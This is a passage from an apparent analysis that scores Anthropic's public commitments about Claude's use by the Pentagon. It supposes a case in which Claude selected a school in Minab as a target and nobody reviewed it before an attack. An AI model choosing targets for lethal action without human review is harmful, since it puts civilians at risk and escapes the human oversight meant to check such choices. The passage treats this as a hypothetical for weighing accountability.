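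The untested claims stay at the observer's starting guess, and the formula can't estimate the one coded as unknown. The Pentagon and its contractors hold most of the evidence that would settle that claim. Suppose the investigation into Minab found that Claude had selected the school and that nobody had reviewed the target before the attack. The third claim would then become "broken", but the Pentagon would have broken it, by using Claude in a way Anthropic's terms forbade. The first claim would still count as kept. Anthropic would then face a new test of whether it kept supplying a customer that had crossed its red line, and the inducement in that test would have to be recorded too.
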